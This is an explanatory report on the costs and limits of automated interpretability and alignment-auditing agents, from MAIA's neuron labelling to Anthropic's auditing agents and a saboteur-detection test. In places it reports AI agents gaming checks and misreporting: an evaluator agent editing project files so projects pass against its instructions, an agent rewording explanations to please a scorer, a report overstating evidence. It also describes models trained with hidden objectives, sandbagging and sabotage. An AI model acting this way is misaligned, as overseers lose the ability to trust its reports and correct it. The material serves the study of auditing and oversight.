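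The MIT team warned that MAIA needed human steering to avoid confirmation bias and conclusions from small samples. In one run, MAIA generated an underwater image that activated a neuron more strongly than any of the 15 real photographs. It then stopped and gave a label that fitted this one image, without checking whether a more general label would also fit. MAIA was instructed to update its hypotheses only when new images produced higher activations than earlier ones, which may have encouraged this. An agent that follows such a rule looks for the strongest activation and may learn little about the images that don't activate the neuron.

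The image tools caused other errors. They were bad at removing things, so the team told MAIA to ask for replacements instead, and they struggled with unusual edits such as turning a person into a vase. If an edit fails to remove the bow tie, an unchanged activation can mislead the agent into concluding that bow ties don't matter. Replacing Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 3 helped on two of the three target models. The average activation on matching images rose from 3.56 to 4.64 for ResNet-152 and from 3.62 to 4.34 for CLIP, but fell slightly for DINO.

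The team also cautioned that a model may still have faults when MAIA finds none. Gardner and colleagues saw the same limit in their edited test items. Having a person review MAIA's reported findings can't remove this limit.

### The price of a description

The MIT team did not report how much time or money each neuron took, for either MAIA or the experts. It said only that proprietary tools brought "prohibitive rate limits and costs".

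Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) give the missing price in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. They ran MAIA with the newer and cheaper GPT-4o, and paid about $65 for 100 neurons of one image classifier, ResNet-50, and $116 for 100 neurons of another, ViT-B-16. These totals include second runs for the roughly 10 ResNet-50 neurons and 20 ViT-B-16 neurons for which MAIA had returned no description. At $150 an hour, the 65 cents spent on each ResNet-50 neuron would buy 16 seconds of an expert's time. Describing all 2,048 neurons in the ResNet-50 layer they tested would cost about $1,300.

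Oikarinen and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions were any good, by a stricter standard than the MIT team's. They wanted to know whether a description fitted a neuron's behaviour on all images, including those that activate it weakly. Let aᵢ be the activation on image i, and let cᵢ be the probability that the described concept is in the image. With means μ and standard deviations σ over N images, the score is the correlation

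ρ = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ − μₐ)(cᵢ − μ_c) / (σₐσ_c).

The score equals 1 if the activation rises and falls exactly in step with the concept. A label that fits the top 15 images can still get a low score if the neuron also responds to many other things.

MAIA's average was 0.125. Linear Explanations, a method fitted to the whole range of activations, scored 0.195, and CLIP-Dissect, which matches a neuron to words from a fixed list in one pass, scored 0.160. MAIA did beat MILAN in an automated version of the test, as it had in the MIT team's test, so MILAN seems to have been a weak baseline. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that methods based on language models gave overly specific labels because they focused on the images that activated each neuron most strongly, and that the quality of the labels varied a lot from neuron to neuron.

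MAIA's instructions were to find the concepts that activate a neuron most, so it lost marks on this test partly for following them. But an auditor usually needs the stricter standard, because a weak response to thousands of ordinary photographs can affect more patients than a strong response to a few odd ones.

Getting the correlation exactly would have required three crowd workers to label every image in the collection, at about $600 per description. The researchers reduced this to 72 cents by choosing 90 informative images, showing each to two workers and correcting statistically for their errors. Checking a description of a ResNet-50 neuron still cost more than producing one with MAIA, even though the workers only had to recognise everyday objects. A dermatologist making the same 180 judgements at five seconds each would take 15 minutes and cost about $38.

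### Later agents

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, a later agent from the same MIT group. SAIA runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and starts much like MAIA, but it then tests its first conclusion. In one example, it first concluded that a classifier recognised teddy bears mainly in educational settings. To test a conclusion like this, a separate model instance writes prompts for 10 images of teddy bears in such settings and 10 of teddy bears elsewhere. If the classifier doesn't score the two groups differently enough, SAIA studies the exceptions and starts another round of experiments. In the teddy bear example, it noticed that the highest scores went to images in which a child was playing with the bear.

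To test SAIA, Li and colleagues built 130 target models with planted behaviours of 18 types. Each combined an object detector with a second detector that lowered the score when some attribute was missing, so a bird detector, for example, worked well only on beaches. SAIA's descriptions predicted the models' scores better than descriptions from a MAIA-style agent with the same language model and tools. They were also better than the best of ten independent runs of that agent, so checking and revising helped more than repeating the search.

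Ten further models relied on two attributes. Five of them required both, such as a wooden bench on a beach, and SAIA found both attributes in four of these. In the other five, either attribute was enough, and SAIA found both in only one, probably because it stopped after finding the first. The MAIA-style agent did not find both attributes in any of the ten models.

SAIA was also weaker on planted biases that ran against stereotype, such as a preference for aprons worn by men. Li and colleagues think the expectations built into the agent's language model influence what it looks for. All 130 models had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure the false-positive rate on harmless models.

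On real models, SAIA reported that CLIP relies on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers, and that YOLOv8, an object detector for self-driving cars, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. An engineer could test either finding and try to fix the problem. A ten-round investigation cost about $3, and each round took 10 to 20 minutes. Most investigations ended after two to four rounds, which would cost around a dollar if cost rises in proportion to the number of rounds.

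*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the loop by replacing the agent and its toolbox with a small language model and an image generator. The language model receives a list of concepts with the activation each has produced, then proposes a new concept, which is scored using five generated images. For one neuron, LINE began with "pool table" and arrived at "weightlifting". After ten rounds, its labels scored 0.95 on average on a standard benchmark, against 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect. This benchmark score is the chance that a generated image of the concept activates the neuron more than a random photograph does. In a quarter of cases, the winning label was one the language model had proposed. Zaigrajew and colleagues did not test LINE against MAIA, and they warn that it will struggle in fields such as medical imaging, where good image generators may not exist.

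Generating images to check a hypothesis has become common. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) measures the share of generated images that activate a neuron and discards the hypothesis if that share is low. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) applies a similar procedure to neurons in the monkey visual system.

MAIA is still used to name concepts. In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) build classifiers that base each prediction on a small set of concepts that a person can inspect. They consider agents like MAIA too expensive for naming a full dictionary of thousands of concepts, but cheap enough for the few dozen that most tasks need. They still want a person to check MAIA's names, and list verifying them as an open problem.

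Skin lesions were the hardest of their image tasks. The classifier needed 135 concepts to reach 90% of its best accuracy. At the prices Oikarinen and colleagues paid, MAIA could name all 135 concepts for $90 to $160. Having a dermatologist check them at $38 each would cost about $5,100.

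## An agent compared with published expert explanations

An auditor can avoid paying a specialist to check an agent's conclusions by giving the agent a problem that specialists have already solved. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, three of whom had helped build MAIA, tried this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (March 2026). Their new agent had to explain what the parts of a language model do when the model completes a simple sentence. At first the agent seemed competitive with the experts, but after a closer look the researchers concluded that the comparison could not establish this.

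### A circuit, from one sentence

GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, usually continues the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads. At each word, a head weights every earlier word and copies information mainly from those with the highest weights. A circuit is the set of heads and other parts that together perform a task. The published account of this circuit sorts 26 heads by job, and Haklay and colleagues used 18 of them, leaving out eight backups. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and the "name movers" copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence.

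Researchers use activation patching to test whether a head contributes to the model's answer. They run the model on the sentence above and on a variant in which Mary gives the drink, so the right answer is "John". They save one head's output from the variant, then run the original sentence again, replacing that head's output with the saved one. If "Mary" becomes less likely, the head contributed to that answer. If nothing changes, the head may be irrelevant, or its output may have been the same in both sentences.

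Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that patching can mislead in both directions. A patch can change the answer through a route that the model never uses on its own. A head that matters can also look useless because other heads take over when it fails. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore count a successful intervention as only moderate evidence for a mechanism and also want tests of alternative routes.

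### The agent and its score

The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1. For each head, it received example sentences and some initial results. It could look up attention weights, run patching experiments and apply the logit lens, which translates a head's output directly into word probabilities. In each round it proposed up to five hypotheses, designed experiments to distinguish between them, and revised them based on the results. Its instructions required it to use patching before drawing any conclusion.

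In one investigation, the agent studied head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small. From the final "to", this head put 81% to 87% of its attention on the person who wasn't giving anything. The agent considered whether the head attended to recipients of gifts, to anyone who wasn't acting, or to a name in a certain position. It tried other verbs, reversed the order of the names, added a third person and replaced the people with companies. It concluded that the head attends to the human recipient and makes the model more likely to output that name. This is close to the explanation given by the experts, who call the head a name mover.

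The researchers repeated this for six published analyses.

| Task | Target model | What the model has to do | Parts in the comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | Name the recipient | 18 |
| Indirect object | Pythia-160M | Name the recipient | 14 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | End "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year | 12 |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 small | Add the last letter of an acronym such as CEO | 8 |
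| Coloured objects | GPT-2 XL | Recall the colour of one of several objects | 27 |
| Entity tracking | Llama-7B | Recall which object is in a given box | 61 |

A language model then sorted the parts into groups with similar functions. GPT-5, the judge model, compared the agent's descriptions with the experts', and another score measured how well the two sets of groups agreed. As a baseline, Claude Opus 4.1 explained the same parts in a single pass over a fixed set of results, without running any experiments.

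The agent made 6,382 tool calls and did about as well as the single pass. Either the experiments were unnecessary or the score could not measure what they added. Haklay and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because the comparison covers only the final answer. For instance, the agent found that the name mover ignores companies, but it got no credit for this because the published description doesn't mention companies.

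### Errors in the answer key

The comparison treats the experts' explanations as correct, but some are incomplete. One published account includes a "previous-token" head, described as attending to the word just before the current one. Haklay and colleagues checked this head on 150 examples and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them.

The expert explanation of entity tracking lists 40 heads as fetching the correct object. On 500 examples, 28 of the 40 gave that object the most attention in fewer than half of cases, and one did so in only 2%. Another head's output pointed most strongly to a wrong object in 66% of examples. The experts may still be right about the group as a whole, but an agent scored against their explanation will lose marks for accurately describing one of these heads.

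### Remembering and guessing

The circuit for Mary and John is famous among interpretability researchers. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude what it knew about the circuit, without tools or web access. Claude correctly listed the three name movers by layer and number, along with the four heads that suppress the repeated name. GPT-5, which served as the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit, though less exactly, so it had seen the answer too.

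Claude had the answer in its training data, but this would have been easy to miss. During the investigations, it never mentioned recognising the task, seldom used the experts' terms, and made mistakes.

To find out how much Claude relied on memory, the researchers corrupted the results of its experiments. They gave it

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

and raised α from 0 to 1. Accuracy on this task fell sharply once α passed 0.7, so memory can't explain everything. Below that level it barely fell. Claude may have been relying on memory there, or it may have recovered the pattern from noisy data.

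Entity tracking raised a different problem. Claude reported each time that it didn't know the published circuit, yet it outlined a plausible one that broadly matched the paper, in which some heads bind objects to boxes and later heads look up the box and copy its contents. Such a task can be done in a limited number of sensible ways, so a model trained on related research can guess one without an experiment. In an audit, such a guess is most likely to be wrong when the target model does something strange, which is when the client most needs the explanation.

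### Circuits with no published answer

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, avoided the problem of memory by using circuits that nobody had written about. Their 84 small models, with 163 parts to explain, implement short programs that count, sort or match symbols. Each program's source code specifies what each part does.

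Their agent, HyVE, observes a part, states a hypothesis and tests it by intervening on the model, with up to three hypotheses per part.

| Model running HyVE | Role of each part correct | Whole task correct | Whole task correct without testing | Code that ran without error | API cost per circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 65% | 93% | $1.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 60% | 52% | $0.92 |
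| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 69% | 80% | $0.40 |

The role scores are less impressive than they look because there were only five roles to choose from, and always picking the most common one would have scored 44%. When the agent had to describe a part's job in its own words, its best average was 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. Testing did help, raising the share of correctly identified tasks by 3 to 14 percentage points.

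HyVE was better at forming hypotheses than at testing them. Human raters gave the hypotheses from these three models an average of 1.94 out of 2 for following from the observations. The plans for testing them averaged between 1.24 and 1.71, and the code then often failed. Marks had described the opposite for people searching for a hidden objective, who spent nearly all their effort finding the hypothesis. But HyVE starts from a circuit that someone has already located, which removes most of the search. Newer models have since replaced all three, and coding errors are probably less common now.

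Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. It identified the task in 76.7% of cases, the same rate as HyVE. But it ran a causal test on only 15 of the 31 circuits. It relied on observation for 12, and for the other 4 it worked out the task from sample inputs and outputs without loading the model. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that the agent tested anything, even with memory ruled out.

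The researchers then tried HyVE on a circuit of 10 parts that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. HyVE described 8 parts correctly with Claude, 6 with GPT-5.4 and only 1 with Gemini, although Gemini had the best explanation scores on the small models. Gemini often treated signals that were merely correlated with the answer as causes of it.

An agent that looked only at attention weights would have reported the wrong role for one head in this circuit. Claude first proposed that the head was a main carrier of the third number, but removing it changed nothing. Claude then proposed that it was a backup, and removed it together with two stronger heads that carry the same number. Accuracy dropped well below the level with only those two removed, as expected if the head was a backup.

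Khan and colleagues have published the benchmark with its answers, so future models may learn those too.

### A check that needs no expert answer

Haklay and colleagues propose a check that uses the target model itself. If two heads do the same job, swapping them should change little. An attention head has two components that can be swapped separately: one determines which words it attends to (KQ), and the other what it copies from them (OV). The researchers swapped each component between every pair of heads in a circuit and measured how far the model's predictions moved over 40 examples. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

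dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV),

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's next-word probabilities before and after the swap. It is zero if the swap changes nothing.

These distances give each head a silhouette score,

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the head's average distance to the other heads in its group and b is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The average over all heads is close to 1 if the groups are tight and well separated, and negative if many heads are closer to another group than to their own.

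| Task | Random groups | Experts | Agent: average / best run | Single pass: average / best run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 / 0.12 | −0.08 / 0.21 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 / 0.15 | 0.00 / 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 / 0.30 | 0.00 / 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.02 / 0.06 |
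| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 / −0.09 | −0.09 / −0.08 |

The experts' groupings beat random ones on all five tasks, so the check measures something real. The agent's average score was close to zero on four tasks and clearly negative on entity tracking. Its runs varied so much that its best grouping beat the experts' on three tasks. On four of the five tasks, groupings with higher silhouette scores tended to agree more with the experts' groupings. The two measures were almost unrelated for Pythia-160M.

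The check is most useful for choosing the best of several runs when no expert answer exists. It also takes little compute. A circuit of 18 heads has 153 pairs, so two swaps per pair over 40 examples come to 12,240 short runs of a small model.

But the method validates only the grouping, not the descriptions. If someone swapped the descriptions of the name movers and the heads that detect repeated names, the silhouette score would stay the same. The researchers applied the method only to attention heads and call it a proof of concept. It also requires the model's weights, so most model users can't use it.

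### Automatic scores for single features

Most automated explanations describe something smaller than a circuit, such as one feature of a sparse autoencoder. The usual way to check one is to give it to a language model and have the model predict which texts will activate the feature. This check doesn't need an expert, but a wrong explanation can still score well.

*Automating interpretability with agents*, by Parkhamchuk and Payne, compares three sources of explanations for 27 features. Their agent scored 81.6%, at $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. Delphi, a standard program that makes a single pass over activating texts, scored 83.8%, and human interpretability researchers scored 67.6%. For one feature, Delphi's explanation was the phrase "so far", which scored 97.5% on predicting which sentences would activate it. A human explanation noted that the feature also responds to "thus far" and "to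 date", and it scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think that the human explanations were better and that the added detail confused the scoring model. The agent adapted to the scorer, and on one feature it made 45 attempts at rewording its explanation to gain 2%, without investigating the feature further.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, reported a more favourable result. After up to four rounds of revision, one of their agent's revised explanations outranked the original for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the language model. However, with random ranking, at least one of four revisions would outrank the original 80% of the time. The agent also revised its explanations to improve on the same measures used to rank them.

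Explanations can score highly even when the model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of language models with random numbers and explained the features of the randomized models. In many settings, these explanations scored about as well as those for the trained models. The random models' features mostly responded to single words or fragments of words, which are easy to describe and predict.

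An explainer can also substitute its own knowledge for the target's. Some methods feed a model's activations to a second language model and ask it questions about them. As a control, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, gave the second model only the original text. With Llama 3.1 8B, it answered 64% of questions correctly, the same as the better of two methods that used the activations. This is the guessing problem again, and an auditor can detect it the same way, by removing the evidence and checking whether the answer changes.

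*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses better tests. It scores an explanation partly on near misses, which are texts that resemble the described pattern but should not activate the feature. The paper's agent, DAFI, scored 91.4% on this test. Claude Code with no spending limit scored 94.0% on a smaller sample, but used over 17 times as many tokens per feature. A judge model graded whether DAFI had correctly linked what activates a feature to what the feature does to the output. Two people then rated 40 features without seeing the judge's scores, and its verdicts matched theirs in 95.0% and 92.5% of cases. A team can check a judge this way once on a small sample, then use it on thousands of other features, provided they resemble the sample.

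### The cost of checking

HyVE's explanations cost at most $1.76 per circuit in API fees. An expert paid $150 an hour who spent just ten minutes checking an explanation would cost $25. Checking an explanation costs more than producing it, as with MAIA's descriptions of ResNet-50 neurons, but the gap is much wider here.

Ten minutes is an optimistic estimate for anything larger than a toy circuit. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner et al., 2026) measured how long experts took to check 30 interpretability projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. Each evaluation, which included rerunning the code and testing whether the findings held elsewhere, took 2.2 hours on average, or $330 at the same wage.

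The researchers also built an agent, MechEvalAgent, to do this checking. It usually took less than half an hour on the AI-generated projects. It caught 67 of the 87 problems the experts had found and reported 51 more that the experts had not. If all 51 were real, the agent found 86% of the 138 known problems and the experts found 63%. Each project had only one human reviewer, who was also one of the researchers, so a second reviewer might have narrowed the gap.

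The agent's agreement with the experts was above 80% when it could run the code, but averaged about 45% when it could only read the report or the files. In one AI-generated project, a replication of the Mary and John circuit, the research agent concluded in its report that the evidence "strongly supports" the published account, although its own test gave the circuit a performance of −4.2%. Bai and colleagues suspect that the research agent was repeating what it remembered. Someone who knew the published result and read only the conclusion would have had little reason to doubt it.

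MechEvalAgent needed supervision too. In early runs it sometimes edited a project's files so that the project would pass, though its instructions forbade this. The researchers restricted its access to files and tracked every change. The agent also missed 20 problems that the experts caught. In one of these, a report presented a number as the average over a whole task when it came from only one part. An expert who spent half an hour on the agent's findings instead of 2.2 hours on the project would cost $75 instead of $330, but would probably miss most problems of that kind.

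## Anthropic's auditing agents in tests and before release

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic audited the model for hidden goals, flattery and other unwanted tendencies. Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at the company, wrote in a thread on the results that the audit had taken "many person-months of investigation". At $150 an hour, a person-month of 160 hours costs $24,000. Two months later, in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic presented three agents that could take over parts of this work.

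Anthropic feared that researchers would not keep up as new models arrived faster, and it had no good way to know what an audit had missed. Agents help with both problems because many can work at once, and researchers can measure what the agents miss by having them replay the same auditing game.

| Agent | Input | Output | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investigator | A target model, with tools to search its training data and look inside it | An explanation of what is wrong with the model | The hidden-objective game | Solved in 13% of single runs, 42% with pooling |
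| Evaluation agent | A researcher's description of one behaviour | A test that measures the behaviour | Ten models with planted behaviours | 88% of runs produced a working test |
| Breadth-first red-teaming agent | Several hundred ideas for provoking bad behaviour | Conversations for a person to review | Ten models with planted behaviours | Found 7 of 10 behaviours |

### The investigator

The investigator agent had to find the root cause of the target model's bad behaviour and list the specific behaviours that followed from it. The target was the model from the hidden-objective game, which Anthropic had trained to exploit reward models' mistakes and to keep quiet about it. The agent had much the same tools as the best-equipped human teams. It could chat with the model, search the training data and examine the features of a sparse autoencoder.

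In one run, the agent used the interpretability tools and guessed that the model recommended bottled water too often. It then asked the model for advice on a trip to Switzerland, and the model told it to pack bottled water, which confirmed the guess. To win the game, the agent also had to work out what this habit had in common with the model's other odd habits, such as putting chocolate in an omelette.

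The agent solved the game in 13% of single runs. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* gives a range of 10% to 13%. All three human teams with access to the training data had solved the same game, so a single run was far less reliable than a team with that access. But the best runs found all 52 planted behaviours, according to DAIR.AI's summary of the work.

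Anthropic attributes the failures mainly to the agent fixating on early hypotheses. An agent that notices strange recipes may spend the rest of its run on food. It will keep finding evidence, because the model does put chocolate in its recipes, but none of it leads to reward models. MAIA had a similar problem when it settled on a label after one striking image. A human team has some protection against this because one member can lose interest in the recipes and look at something else.

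The agent also had weaknesses that people mostly don't. Wyatt Boyer's reading-group notes on *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* list trouble keeping track of tasks, reluctance to use some of the tools, and a habit of reading only the first page of a tool's results. Reading only the first page hurt the agent in this game because the decisive documents were a very small part of the data. Some runs completely ignored the pretraining data, which contained those documents.

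According to Boyer's notes, the agent did far worse when its interpretability tools searched all three kinds of training data than when they searched only pretraining data. Restricting the tools to pretraining data removes distractions, but it also gives the agent part of the answer, because an auditor of a real model doesn't know which kind of data to search.

The agent seemed to need either semantic search or the interpretability tools to win at all. The provider has both, so it could use this agent as designed, but a hospital that buys a finished product has neither.

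### Pooling ten runs

To counter the fixation, Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and gave their findings to a "super-agent", which started with ten randomly chosen reports from earlier runs and continued the investigation. This raised the solve rate from 13% to 42%.

A simple calculation shows how much more was possible. If each run succeeds with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is

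P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each run has a 13% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent runs succeeds is 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or about 75%. At the lower single-run figure of 10%, it is about 65%. The super-agent's 42% is roughly the chance that at least one of four independent runs succeeds at the 13% rate.

Shared mistakes across runs, the usual explanation when pooling helps less than expected, don't explain much here. Every run started from the same state and investigated the same model, so the runs differed only by chance, and the 13% success rate already reflects how hard this model was. Ten reports drawn at random should therefore include a correct one about three times in four.

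Most of the loss must have occurred afterwards, when the super-agent had a correct explanation among its reports but didn't choose it. If it won only with sets of reports that included a correct one, it recognised the answer in about 56% of those sets (0.42 / 0.75). If it sometimes won without a correct report, that rate was lower.

Recognising the right answer was hard partly because it was usually in the minority. On average, only 1.3 of the ten reports were right, so a majority vote would almost never have worked. Exactly one report would be right in 37% of cases, which is about half of the cases with at least one right report.

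The wrong reports probably had real evidence behind them too. A report that the model is obsessed with chocolate can cite dozens of real conversations. The right explanation also covers the bottled water, the film recommendations and the appeals to vote, and it predicts habits nobody has looked for yet. An agent can test such a prediction, as the red team did when it checked whether the model exploited mistakes it had not been rewarded for exploiting. Marks thought that, for people, testing was the easy part of an audit, but the gap between 42% and 75% suggests that it was not easy for these agents. *AuditBench*, a later benchmark of 56 models with planted behaviours, also found that agents often fail to turn good evidence into the right hypothesis.

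In a planted game, the researchers know the answer, so they can mark each report right or wrong, but a client with a real model would receive ten reports that mostly contradict one another. If an expert needs half an hour to judge each one, getting closer to 75% would take 5 hours and cost $750, provided the expert recognises the right report. Each run took between 3 and 8 hours, depending on which tools the agent used, but ten can run in parallel overnight.

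Pooling helps less when the agent can never find some flaws. In an invented example, an agent succeeds in 26% of runs on half of all models and never on the other half, so its average is still 13%. At least one of ten runs would succeed on 95% of the easier models and on none of the others, or about 48% overall, even if every success were recognized. A client can't tell from ten failures which kind of model it has.

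The 42% may also overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic used the hidden-objective game both to develop and to test it. The researchers took steps against overfitting but caution that the results may not carry over to other models. However, the agents are from mid-2025, and the models that run such agents have become much more capable since.

### An agent that builds the test

Once an auditor suspects a behaviour, the evaluation agent measures how often it occurs, working from a written description of it. The agent plans the test, writes the prompts and the code that runs them and grades the responses, and analyses the results, using Claude Code to carry out the plan.

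One of its to-do lists shows what work the agent replaces. The agent planned to read the existing files, then generate pairs of questions, with one framed as AI safety work and the other framed neutrally. It would then write a script to sample and grade the answers, add functions for analysis and reporting, write documentation, and run a trial on a model. The paired questions use the same method as the edited test items of Gardner and colleagues, who doubted in 2020 that a program could write the harder ones. The hours spent designing data, d in the cost formula, fall to nearly zero.

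To check the evaluation agent's tests, Anthropic made ten models with known behaviours. It did this with system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation begins. One prompt, for example, told the model to defer excessively to the user. The agent received a description of the behaviour, and its test succeeded if it distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it.

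This worked in 88% of runs, or 44 of 50 based on VentureBeat's report of five runs per model. The failures were concentrated in three behaviours, which were self-promotion, cheating on coding tasks by hard-coding the test answers, and deliberately doing poor work on research. If the other seven behaviours succeeded every time, those three succeeded in 9 of 15 runs.

Anthropic summarised this as 88% of the evaluations "measure what they're supposed to", which is slightly stronger than the test supports. A model instructed to be deferential may also write longer answers, so an evaluation that actually measured length would still distinguish it from an ordinary model. Comparing the deferential model with models that have other planted behaviours would rule out much of this problem. Even then, an evaluation that detects a behaviour written into a system prompt may miss a weaker version that arose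 in training.

Still, this way of checking a test is cheap, and people who use a model can do it themselves. A hospital that wants to know whether a chatbot gives in to patients who demand antibiotics could write a system prompt that tells the chatbot to give in, then see whether its test detects the behavior. The hospital would need only permission to set the system prompt, not the model's weights or training data.

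Access to the target model while designing the test helped the agent only a little. Giving the agent an example prompt that triggered the behaviour made its tests worse, apparently because it then wrote variations on the example and neglected other situations. People who commission such a test may get better results by describing the behaviour carefully and leaving out the example.

Boyer's notes also list typical flaws in the agent's plans: too many metrics, samples that were too small, unrealistic prompts, and variants of a prompt that added no information. The first two are statistical errors that can produce a wrong conclusion from a test that looks professional. Suppose one model misbehaves on 10% of prompts and another on 20%. With n prompts for each, the standard error of the difference is

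SE = √[(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / n] = 0.5 / √n.

With 20 prompts, the standard error is 11 percentage points, larger than the difference itself. With 100 prompts, it falls to 5 points. Adding metrics, in contrast, raises the risk of a false alarm. If a test has ten independent metrics, each with a 5% chance of showing a difference where none exists, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. A statistician could spot both errors in a few minutes, so statistical review would be a good use of some of the hours saved on data design.

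Anthropic has used the agent on real work and adopted several complex evaluations it built. The agent was good at reproducing published evaluations from a paper and its code, and at converting them between formats. It was less useful for new questions, though it did come up with a good one in a few narrow areas.

### An agent that holds hundreds of conversations

The evaluation agent needs someone to describe a behaviour before it can start. The breadth-first red-teaming agent, like the investigator, looks for behaviours that nobody has described, but only by talking to the target. It starts from a list of seed instructions, each a short idea for how to provoke a model. For every seed, the agent plans privately, writes a system prompt for the target, plays the user, and invents tools and their results. It can also write words into the target's replies, or rewind the conversation and try again.

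In the test, the agent ran two conversations for each of 255 seeds, or 510 per model. A filter kept the 60 most concerning conversations, and the researchers measured how many of these showed the planted behaviour. The agent uncovered 7 of the 10 behaviours.

Conversation can affect the auditor too. When one target had instructions to become peppier as a conversation went on, the agent's own messages also became peppier. More seriously, the agent sometimes discovered the planted behaviour by getting the target to reveal its system prompt. This counts as a find in a test with prompted models, but a flaw acquired in training isn't written in a system prompt.

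One reader of *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* asked on LessWrong why all the agents had trouble with poor research work and hard-coded tests, which are among the more dangerous behaviours. A likely reason is that both appear only when the model is doing demanding work. The red-teaming agent's coding problems were not very hard, and a model that can easily solve a problem has little reason to cheat on it. An agent can invent a lonely user much more easily than a realistic software project with a difficult bug.

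In this scheme, people write the seeds and read the resulting conversations. If each conversation takes five minutes to read (a guess), the 60 that pass the filter take 5 hours, or $750 per model. Reading all 510 would take over 42 hours.

Anthropic had built this agent for the Claude Opus 4 audit. Bowman recalls that it began as one item on a long to-do list, grew into a project of several months, and produced most of what he considered the most valuable evidence about the model. One finding was that two copies of Claude left to talk to each other tended to drift into what the company called "spiritual bliss", with declarations of gratitude and awe. Researchers still supplied a couple of hundred ideas for the agent to pursue, a step Bowman described as hard to automate, and he spent 30 or 40 hours reading the model's output. At $150 an hour, that reading would cost $4,500 to $6,000.

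In the same audit, one problem turned out to have a cause that no amount of conversation with the model would have revealed. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 were far too willing to play an evil character if the system prompt asked for one, and this persisted through a good deal of safety training. A colleague who worked on that training noticed that the team had left out a dataset prepared for this problem, at least partly because of a typing error in a configuration file. An outside auditor could have documented the behaviour thoroughly without finding the cause, which the team needed to know to fix it.

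The investigator found ways to get harmful content out of released or nearly released models, but missed subtler behaviours such as blackmail and taking too much initiative. People working on the Claude Opus 4 audit found both of these behaviours.

### Five models, three of them saboteurs

Anthropic uses its current models to help develop the next ones, so a model inclined to sabotage the company would have many opportunities. In January 2026, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether the company's pre-release audit would catch such a model if it did not try to hide.

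The researchers made five models from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew Anthropic's internal systems. Two were benign and three were saboteurs. To train the saboteurs, the researchers instructed a model to sabotage Anthropic's work, recorded what it did, deleted the instruction and the model's private reasoning, and trained on what remained. The instruction called for flagrant damage for one saboteur and subtle damage for the other two, though the models trained on subtle damage also sometimes sabotaged openly.

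| Model | Additional training | Agent's own report or average scores pointed to sabotage | Researcher's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4.5 Internal | None | No | Benign |
| Claude Constitution | Documents about Claude's principles | No | Benign |
| Coding and questions | Subtle sabotage of coding and of answers to staff | No | Saboteur |
| Documents and coding | Subtle sabotage of coding, plus documents giving a motive | No | Saboteur |
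| Flagrant coding | Flagrant sabotage of coding | Yes | Saboteur |

The auditing agent was an internal version of Petri, a red-teaming agent that outsiders can also use. From about 700 seed instructions it produced about 2,100 transcripts, scored each for various kinds of misbehaviour, summarised each one, and wrote an overall report. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. Even if the 2,100 transcripts were the total for all five models, he would have had under four seconds to read each one.

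He got all five right. For the saboteurs, he put the chance of sabotage above 97% and would have tried hard to block a broad release. For the benign models, he put it below 50%, though he saw some warning signs that he would have followed up in a real audit. His time cost $300, or $60 per model, not counting computing costs. The much harder search in the sandbagging game had cost $7,200 per model.

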